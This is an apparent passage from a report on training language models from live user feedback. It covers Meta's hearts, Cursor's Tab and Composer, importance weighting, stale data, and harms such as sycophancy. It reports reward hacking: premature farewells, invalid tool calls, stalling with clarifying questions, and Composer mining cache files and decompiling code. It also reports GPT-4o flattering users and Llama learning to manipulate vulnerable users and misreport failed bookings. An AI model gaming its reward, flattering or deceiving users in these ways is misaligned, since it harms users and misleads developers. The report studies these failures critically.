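| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is large enough to be convincing. With a million prompts per version, there would be about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000, and the 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval is 0.7% to 19%, assuming that prompts are independent. But some people leave many hearts and most leave none, so the true uncertainty is greater. If this clustering raised the variance by a factor of 1.8, as in the test plan above, this interval would include zero.

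Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the moderate version and 16% with the aggressive one. But the helpfulness model learned from pairs with the loss function given above, so its scores have no natural zero, and percentages of them mean little. The gaps between scores are easier to interpret. If a typical pair of replies differs by the average gap, the baseline's reply would win 52% of comparisons with the moderate version (a gap of 0.07) and 56% with the aggressive one (a gap of 0.25). Safety violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points respectively, although safety kept the same weight. The claim in the paper's introduction that the method maintained helpfulness and safety is therefore overstated.

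Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so the team considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

The aggressive version also overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. Users often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model learned to say goodbye before the conversation was ending. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the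 baseline.

The farewells themselves probably explain little of the gain. Even if adding "bye" doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, raising the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall rate by only about 2%. Ending conversations early could matter more because Meta measured hearts per prompt. If 1,000 conversations of five replies each get five hearts in total, the rate is 0.1%. If they stop after four replies and still get five hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Counting hearts per user would separate the two explanations.

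To prevent repeated farewells, Meta tried several weights and preferred the moderate one, which produced none. As future work, it proposes counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye would add to the reward at the end of a chat but not in the middle.

### Accepted suggestions and kept edits at Cursor

Cursor gets its feedback from what programmers do with the code a model writes. The only detailed account of the system is in posts by the company, which sells the models it describes.

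It started with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The post by Jackson and colleagues gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to others. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next update.

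The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The training mainly taught Tab when not to make a suggestion. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

Composer is a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks, and most of its training takes place in simulated environments. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer fairly well, but Jackson and colleagues argue that the programmer is much harder to copy. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a spring 2026 interview, that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently in it. Training on real use avoids both problems.

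The company's March 2026 post describes a cycle of about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor turns these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates new weights for the model.
4. It runs the updated model on its test suites, including CursorBench, a private set of engineering tasks taken mostly from its own code.
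5. If the model shows no significant regression, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

Cassano said the company looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with an output, but declined to describe the reward in detail. The published examples include whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The second is implicit feedback that retrospective methods also look for in logs.

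Cursor reports three results from live comparisons of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 20% of users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, the rate would have fallen to 19.4%. Detecting a difference that small takes about 63,000 conversations per group by the formula in the test plan, and Cursor could easily collect that many. The first two results measure much the same things as the reward seems to, so they confirm that training raised the reward with live users but are weaker evidence that the code improved.

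An outside team has tried to copy the method for Tab. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. The team had too few real users, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the code instead. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 3,000 examples raised its test score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. The experiment shows that such a system can raise the ratings a language model gives, but it doesn't confirm Cursor's results with programmers.

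### Two faults in Composer's reward

The March post also describes two ways in which Composer gained reward without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which a model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor hasn't published its reward values, but made-up values show why this happened. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an invalid call effectively earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call earns −1, a real attempt is the better choice.

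The second fault was harder to spot because asking a clarifying question is often right when a request is ambiguous, just as Tab should sometimes make no suggestion. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking a question delayed any risk of a penalty, and Composer began to ask in order to avoid risky edits. In the simple version, asking gets a reward of 0, which is better than editing whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor says that because of a quirk in its real reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply if left alone. The company noticed the trend while monitoring Composer and changed the reward to stop it, but did not publish the new formula. One possible fix would be a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.2, editing would become the better choice once the chance of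 success passed 40%.

Both faults came from outcomes that the reward left out. A fixed log can have the same gaps; ReSpect, for example, has no label for the last reply in a conversation. But training on a fixed log doesn't add unlabelled examples to it, whereas a model in a live loop can change its behaviour in ways that leave more of its replies unpenalised. The same can happen, more slowly, with a retrospective method that redeploys its model in rounds.

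Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that the hacking is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score, while real users who need working code will object, so each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing. It is less convincing for clarifying questions, which seem reasonable one at a time, and Cursor caught that problem by monitoring the overall editing rate. At Meta, the version that said goodbye too often got the most hearts. Live users limit reward hacking only if they notice it, dislike it and show their dislike in a way that affects the reward.

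### Later changes at Cursor

Later accounts suggest that live training is only a small part of how Cursor improves its models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a method close to hindsight self-distillation, except that a short hint from the training software replaces the user's next message. When the model makes a mistake in a long task, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts the hint at that point, for example a list of the available tools. One bad call barely affects the single reward for a session of hundreds of tool calls, but the hint corrects that call directly.

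The same post reports reward hacking in simulated tasks. Cursor had deleted features from working programs and asked Composer to rebuild them. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out the deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of a missing interface. These tasks had no users who could object, and Cursor found the cases with automated monitoring.

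*Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026), a talk about training at Cursor, describes a slower way to use feedback. Users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and leave comments, which Cursor sorts to find the model's weaknesses. It then builds tests and harder training tasks around those weaknesses, and compares checkpoints in live use to see which one users prefer. Complaints therefore influence the next model's training tasks but are not used directly as rewards. This takes longer than five hours, but it lets staff decide whether a complaint was fair.

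Neither the Composer 2.5 announcement nor Robinson's talk mentions the five-hour loop, so it isn't clear whether Cursor still runs it in that form. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, SpaceX completed the purchase in August 2026, and Cursor named Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two companies could build together. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 30 that the product is now called Grok Build.

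### What each signal misses and how long it takes

The table compares the signals. The time for annotators comes from the invented example of 10,000 comparisons.

| Signal | Wait for the signal | Time to update the model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' comparisons | About five days per round | Further training and testing after each round | Whether the answer worked for the person who asked |
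| Hearts on Meta AI | During the chat, if a heart comes at all | One to two days of training, after collecting the hearts | Factual errors, complaints, and useful replies that nobody feels like rewarding |
| Accepted Tab suggestions | Seconds | 1.5 to 2 hours | Whether the accepted code was correct |
| Responses to Composer's edits | Within an hour | About five hours | Faults that appear later |

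Annotators are the slowest source of feedback, but they can judge any reply the developer chooses and compare several replies to one request. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, explains why such comparisons are useful. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the developer can see which attempts did better. A live user normally sees only one attempt. If the user keeps the edit, Composer may have done well or the task may have been easy, and it takes a lot of data to tell which.

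Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" for this stage of the technology. Each update has to be large, and many chips sit idle while Cursor waits for new responses. The model also has to be good before the process can start, because people won't use a bad one or give feedback on it. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation first, where an untested model's strange outputs waste computing time rather than a customer's time.

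Quick feedback can also be incomplete. A programmer may keep an edit for an hour and find a serious bug in it the following week. By then, the edit would already have counted as a success, and a model on a five-hour cycle would have been updated about 33 more times. Cursor expects to wait longer for feedback as Composer takes on longer tasks and returns to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. Cassano said the company was shortening its cycle while it looked for stable settings, but would have to lengthen it again for longer tasks.

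A developer who trains from a log can wait until the outcome is known before labeling a reply. For example, the developer could label last month's edits by whether they are still in the code today, which would catch many of the bugs that waiting only an hour would miss. However, the replies in that log come from a month-old model.

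## How much it matters that the data come from the current model

A month-old log records how users reacted to the model as it was then. It contains complaints about mistakes that the current model may no longer make, and it lacks reactions to replies that the model has only recently started giving, such as a one-word answer. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes a similar problem with fixed sets of comparisons, which can hide cases where the current model ranks replies wrongly.

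When the logged conversations come from a different model, the mismatch exists from the start. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared models' own replies to 2,000 requests with replies from an existing dataset. The models assigned their own replies the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Users change as well. People who have learned that a chatbot pads its answers may start adding "one word only" to their questions. Padding would then be more common in an old log than in conversations with today's users.

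### Importance weighting and its cost

Importance weighting corrects for the change in the model. As *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) sets out, it multiplies each logged result by a ratio, the probability of the reply under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

w = π_new(y | x) ÷ π_old(y | x)

Each logged reply is weighted by the new model's probability of giving it, divided by the old model's probability, which is called the propensity. Suppose a log holds 1,000 answers to the question about water: 600 copies of the long reply, 200 of "YES" and 200 other replies. Users were satisfied with 30%, 90% and 50% of these respectively, or 46% overall. A new model gives the long reply with probability 0.06, "YES" with 0.74 and other replies with 0.2, so the weights are 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, 0.74/0.2 = 3.7 and 0.2/0.2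 = 1. The weighted number of satisfied users is 180 × 0.1 + 180 × 3.7 + 100 × 1 = 784. The developer can therefore predict, without showing the new model to anyone, that it will satisfy about 78% of users.

This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 fresh answers, because it depends mostly on the 200 "YES" replies. The effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², is 340, so the log gives about as much precision as 340 fresh answers. If the old model never gave a particular reply, the log has no examples of it to weight. The method also assumes that the same kinds of people ask the same questions and react in the same way, so it doesn't correct for changes in users.

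Long replies make the loss much worse, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it makes each one 2% less likely, the weight is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. The first reply would count almost 3,000 times as much as the second, even though no token's probability has changed by more than 2%.

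In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel out when multiplied. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) tracked the logarithm of the running product during training and found that its spread grew roughly with the square root of the position in the reply. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of s, and the product is roughly log-normal, the effective share of a set of logged T-token replies is exp(−T × s²). The table uses s = 0.1, so a typical token's probability has changed by about 10%.

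| Tokens per reply | Effective size of a log of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6,070 |
| 200 | 1,350 |
| 500 | 67 |
| 1,000 | About 1 |

ReSpect avoids most of this problem because each of its actions is a single short command.

### Clipping and per-token corrections

For longer replies, most training methods give each token its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. Each token in the first example then has a weight of 1.02 instead of 52.

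They also clip the ratios. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) describes clipping in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several replies to each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The usual limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If the probability of a token in a good reply rises from 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3, and the algorithm stops raising it. If the probability of a token in a bad reply falls from 0.10 to 0.07, its ratio is 0.7, and the algorithm stops lowering it.

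*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tested the importance-ratio correction and the clipping separately on Countdown, an arithmetic task. Training remained stable without the correction but became unstable without the clipping. Training used only a few updates per batch, so the data were never very old. With data this recent, limiting how much the model changes seems to matter more than weighting the examples correctly.

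With older data, per-token ratios have a weakness: they correct the choice of each token but not the text before it. Take the logged reply "YES, water is wet." A model that now almost always stops after "YES" would hardly ever reach the word "water". But "water" is still a likely word once "YES," is in place, so its own ratio looks normal and training keeps adjusting it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) gives a limit on the resulting error in expected reward:

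error ≤ A × T² × κ

Here A is a bound on how much better or worse than average one choice of token can be, T is the number of tokens, and κ is the average per-token divergence between the two policies. If the divergence per token stays the same, doubling the length of the reply quadruples the possible error.

Tian and colleagues saw this problem when they widened the clipping range to between 0 and 5 so that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could learn more from old samples. The model improved quickly and then collapsed. The warning sign was a bad reply containing a token whose ratio had fallen below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. Excluding only those tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse, but also excluding the tokens after them did. In the water example, that would mean excluding "water is wet" as well as the comma. By default, their method drops the whole bad reply if it contains such a token.

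Another compromise is to use the geometric mean of a reply's token ratios, as *EPIC* (2026) describes for an algorithm called GSPO. For the reply whose product was 52, the mean is 1.02. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) shows that the mean's possible range doesn't grow with the length of the reply. However, the mean isn't an exact importance weight, and every token in the reply gets the same weight.

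### When nobody stored the probabilities

All these corrections need the old model's probabilities, which researchers who use WildChat don't have.

One option is to estimate the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a health-coaching system by training classifiers to predict the tool and style the system would choose at each turn. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average for tools and 5 for styles. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) also estimated the old policy, using four datasets from teaching software. The new policies did better than the old ones on held-out data, but the estimates of their value differed from one another when a new policy was very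 different from the old one.

This approach suits choices among a few tools or exercises, but not free-text replies, which have far too many alternatives. The estimates can also be biased if the old system used information missing from the log, such as a user's saved memories. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that most results on judging a new policy from old data assume that the old policy is known.

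A developer can instead use a loss that doesn't need propensities, such as filtered fine-tuning or DPO, or accept some bias, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with the off-policy form of self-distillation. The developer can also keep only the logged requests, have the current model write new replies, and score them with a reward model, as in the online DPO described earlier.

### Comparisons with the same feedback

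To measure how much stale data hurts performance, researchers keep the source of the reward fixed and vary how recently the model wrote the replies. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The Google DeepMind team mostly trained 770-million-parameter models and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. The offline policies learned directly from a fixed set of labelled pairs. For the online policies, the team used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged the policies' new replies. Both methods used the same loss, and the team compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model.

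Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four tasks, even though the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for chat comparisons and harmlessness.

The team then saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and trained a new model offline on the result. This model was trained on the same replies as the online one, but it did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four tasks. Slight shuffling did no harm. Pairs generated by the best online policies also didn't help much, which suggests that good replies are of limited use if the model being trained wouldn't yet produce them. With a simpler loss that only imitates the winning reply, much like filtered fine-tuning, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

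Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how often they gave the latest weights to the copy of the model that writes replies. The first column of scores comes from their mathematics runs, and the other two come from their runs on WildChat requests, which used a reward model.

| When the writing copy gets new weights | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
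|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Only before training (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Offline training scored 5 points lower than online training in mathematics, and 30 and 12 points lower on the chat tests. In mathematics, refreshing the copy of the model that generates the data every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, but on WildChat requests an interval of 100 made training too unstable. The 30-point gap may partly reflect reward hacking, because the reward model gave higher scores to long replies and the online models learned to write them, although AlpacaEval adjusts for length.

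The offline replies in this experiment came from Llama itself, just before training began. A log of ChatGPT's replies differs more from what Llama writes during training, so using one may hurt results more than the table shows.

Tian and colleagues tested much longer intervals in May 2026. They gave each of five models 4,096 updates and the same number of sampled replies, on problems whose answers a program could check. Standard GRPO, with fresh replies every 4 updates, needed 1,024 rounds of sampling, while an interval of 1,024 updates needed four rounds. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The modified version uses the wider clipping range and drops the dangerous bad replies.

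| Model | Every 4 updates, standard | Every 1,024, standard | Every 1,024, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

With the standard algorithm, training on old data lowered scores by 4 to 9 points. The modified version recovered the full loss for four of the five models, and training took about two thirds as long as with frequent sampling. Sampling new data a few times during training still helped. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the modified version scored 48.0% with four rounds of sampling, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. The team picked each run's best checkpoint using the same tests that produced these scores, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

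Shorter delays can also do harm without such a remedy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy fell with each of three common algorithms as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

The evidence from preference training in several languages is weaker. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on either its own replies or those of a smaller model, aya-3B, and used the same reward model to rank both sets. Averaged over seven languages, joint training raised scores by 0.4 points with EuroLLM-9B's own replies and 0.2 points with aya-3B's. The smaller model may also have written worse replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote them.

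In a separate test on Danish, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training amplified the reward model's errors, but they call the result suggestive because the test covered one language and used fewer samples per request. The offline replies had also come from the starting model, and a single pass through the data took only about 310 updates, so the model had little time to diverge from the one that wrote them.

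None of these experiments used reactions from real users. A program or reward model can score a new reply immediately, so fresh data require only computing time. With users, the developer has to release the new model and wait for people to react, and many never will. The experiments therefore show how much stale replies reduce performance when fresh feedback is easy to get, but not whether a recent but sparse set of user reactions is better than a large old one. Testing that would require collecting equal numbers of user reactions under different release schedules.

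### Whether on-policy data reduce forgetting

Training on one task can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the other two tasks, as well as mathematics and safety. Supervised training used correct replies from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while GRPO used replies from the model being trained and rewarded the correct ones.

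With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised training lowered scores on the other tasks by 5.6 to 38.5 points, depending on the model and the training task. GRPO never lowered them by more than 3.4 points. For example, supervised training on arithmetic raised Llama's arithmetic score by 25.5 points and lowered its scores on the other tasks by 36.4 points on average. GRPO raised its arithmetic score by 60.4 points and left the others about the same.

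The two methods differ in more than their data, so the team tested other explanations. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model usually made little difference. REINFORCE, which doesn't compare replies within a group, learned less than GRPO but forgot nearly as little. Supervised training on correct replies that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new replies at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting.

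This last result is encouraging for retrospective training in rounds, because the deployed model writes new replies for each round. It is less encouraging for a method that makes many passes over one old log or, like ReSpect, keeps adding older data to the training set.

Even with on-policy data, a model can lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In Lanchantin's experiment, fully online training on WildChat requests lowered Llama's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on WildChat requests and math problems together raised it to 57.3. But adding general data doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal and general data and found that the general data protected some abilities and harmed others.

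### How often to update

Collecting data in rounds is enough if the model changes little between writing a reply and training on the feedback. The number of updates in one pass through a round's data is the number of labelled replies divided by the batch size. With batches of 32, a round of 3,200 replies gives 100 updates, the interval that matched online training in Lanchantin's mathematics test. A round of 32,768 replies gives 1,024 updates, which worked for Tian and colleagues only with stored probabilities and their modified algorithm.

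These counts are only a rough guide, because an update can be large or small. A developer can measure the change by comparing old and new token probabilities on a sample of logged replies. By the formula above, half the effective sample remains when T × s² is 0.69. For replies of 200 tokens, this means s is about 0.06, a typical change of 6% per token. This limit is cautious, since per-token methods can handle larger changes.

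Suppose a product has 5,000 conversations a day and gets 1,000 usable labels from them. It would collect a round of 3,200 labels in about three days, but the live comparison described earlier needs about 47,500 conversations, which would take nearly ten days. Testing would therefore limit the schedule more than stale data would. A ten-day round would contain about 10,000 labels, or 310 updates, so it would be worth storing the probabilities.

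A product with a million conversations a day could collect 3,200 labels in 23 minutes and run the same live comparison in just over an hour. It could also use batches of 2,000 and make 100 updates a day. But larger batches can reduce accuracy. When Tian and colleagues trained on a fixed set of replies, accuracy was 44.2% after 1,259 small-batch updates and 41.9% after 157 large-batch updates, even though the small batches involved more stale data.

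Very frequent releases are also hard to test one at a time. If a month of training would reduce the complaint rate by 2 percentage points, each of 30 equal daily releases would reduce it by about 0.07 points. Detecting a difference one thirtieth as large takes about 900 times as many conversations, so the company would have to test the combined effect of many releases.

The age of the data also depends on how long feedback takes to arrive. If a bug takes a week to appear, feedback about it would apply to a model more than 30 versions old on Cursor's five-hour cycle, but only one version old with weekly rounds. If the developer leaves the model unchanged until the feedback arrives, the data stay on-policy however long that takes.

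Delaying an update leaves users with faults that training could have fixed. If an update would lower the complaint rate from 20% to 18%, delaying it by ten days causes 1,000 extra complaints for the smaller product and 200,000 for the larger one. The larger product gains more from short rounds, and it has enough users to collect the data for each round and test the result quickly.

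## Preventing harm from learning on user feedback

Short rounds let users benefit from improvements sooner, but they can spread harmful behaviour just as quickly, and users may approve of that behaviour.

Suppose people show a chatbot business plans that all have a serious flaw. The model praises the plan in 20% of its replies and points out the flaw in the other 80%. Users approve of 80% of the praise and 60% of the criticism, so out of 1,000 replies, the log contains 160 approved replies that praise a plan and 480 that criticise one. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the approved replies and the model learns to match them, it will praise 25% of plans (160 out of 640). If the developer repeats this process with each new model's replies, the model will praise 51% of flawed plans after five rounds in total. Overall approval will rise from 64% to 70%, so the model will appear to the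 developer to be steadily improving.

The model gets worse even though every label in this example is correct. It can also apply what it learned to other requests. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) note that agreeing with users is often right. When users' claims in the data are mostly correct, training may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

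At least four kinds of harm can develop in this way, and they differ in who rewards them.

| Harm | Who rewards it | Why more feedback doesn't remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Many ordinary users | The preference is real, so more data confirms it |
| Manipulation | A few susceptible users | The model can learn to recognise them |
| Loss of justified refusals | People who wanted the refused answer | Users seldom reward a refusal |
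| Poisoning | People who rate replies dishonestly on purpose | Honest ratings may not cancel out the dishonest ones |

*WildReward* corrects the labels on complaints about justified refusals, which can fix much of the refusal problem. However, Liu and colleagues also found users praising replies to requests that the model should have refused. The other three harms are harder to find in the labels.

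### How much people prefer agreement

People tend to rate agreeable replies more highly. In both experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies and trusted the sycophantic model more.

How strongly people prefer agreeable replies depends on who is judging and what the user has said. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored how agreeable the replies were in three sets of human comparisons. The table shows how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

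| Who judged the replies | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and a tie was the most common result in all three sets. But when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement, while the annotators in five countries slightly opposed it. This suggests that feedback from users is more likely to encourage flattery than feedback from annotators, although the three sets also differ in their questions and replies.

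*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with nearly 400 people, who discussed policy questions with it or asked it for feedback on emails they had written. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. On a separate benchmark where a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, this version was accurate 81.9% of the time, versus 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to agree. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

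Participants didn't rate the most sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model. Each study had about 50 people per version, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, and the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. Either way, a developer who trains on satisfaction faces the same danger, because the ratings favour moving away from the most accurate version.

### The GPT-4o rollback

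In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. Neither post gives the reward weights or describes a version trained without the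 ratings, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to elicit such agreement, but the result suggests a risk for methods such as RLHI, which puts a summary of the user's preferences in the prompt.

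Before the release, OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good |
| Live comparison with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' unease and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision. The rollout to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, about three days after the rollout began, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,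 which took about 24 hours and was complete about five days after the rollout began.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when live comparisons look good. The posts came too early to show whether these changes worked.

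### Manipulating the users who respond to it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied whether training could produce behaviour that is worse than flattering everyone and harder to notice, because most users would never see it. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, trained it with KTO on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then repeated this with the new model. The conversations started from about 128,000 invented situations, divided among four settings.

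| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about a booking error | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

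Llama had already undergone safety training and behaved well in nearly all these settings at the start, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The team then repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished them using clues in their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or dependent. The model also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions differed in other ways.

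A hypothetical example shows how such targeting can raise approval. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and 30% of them approve of honest advice while 90% approve of encouragement. Among all other users, 80% approve of honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice earns 79% approval overall, and encouraging only the susceptible users raises this to 80.2%. The gain is small, but no other user's approval falls, so the ratings include no penalty for the targeting. Someone reading 100 random conversations would see about two with susceptible users.

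Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing general safety data into each round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests were poor at finding the problem anyway, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

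The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried varying the instructions, rating harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the filter. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded and instead steered them away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

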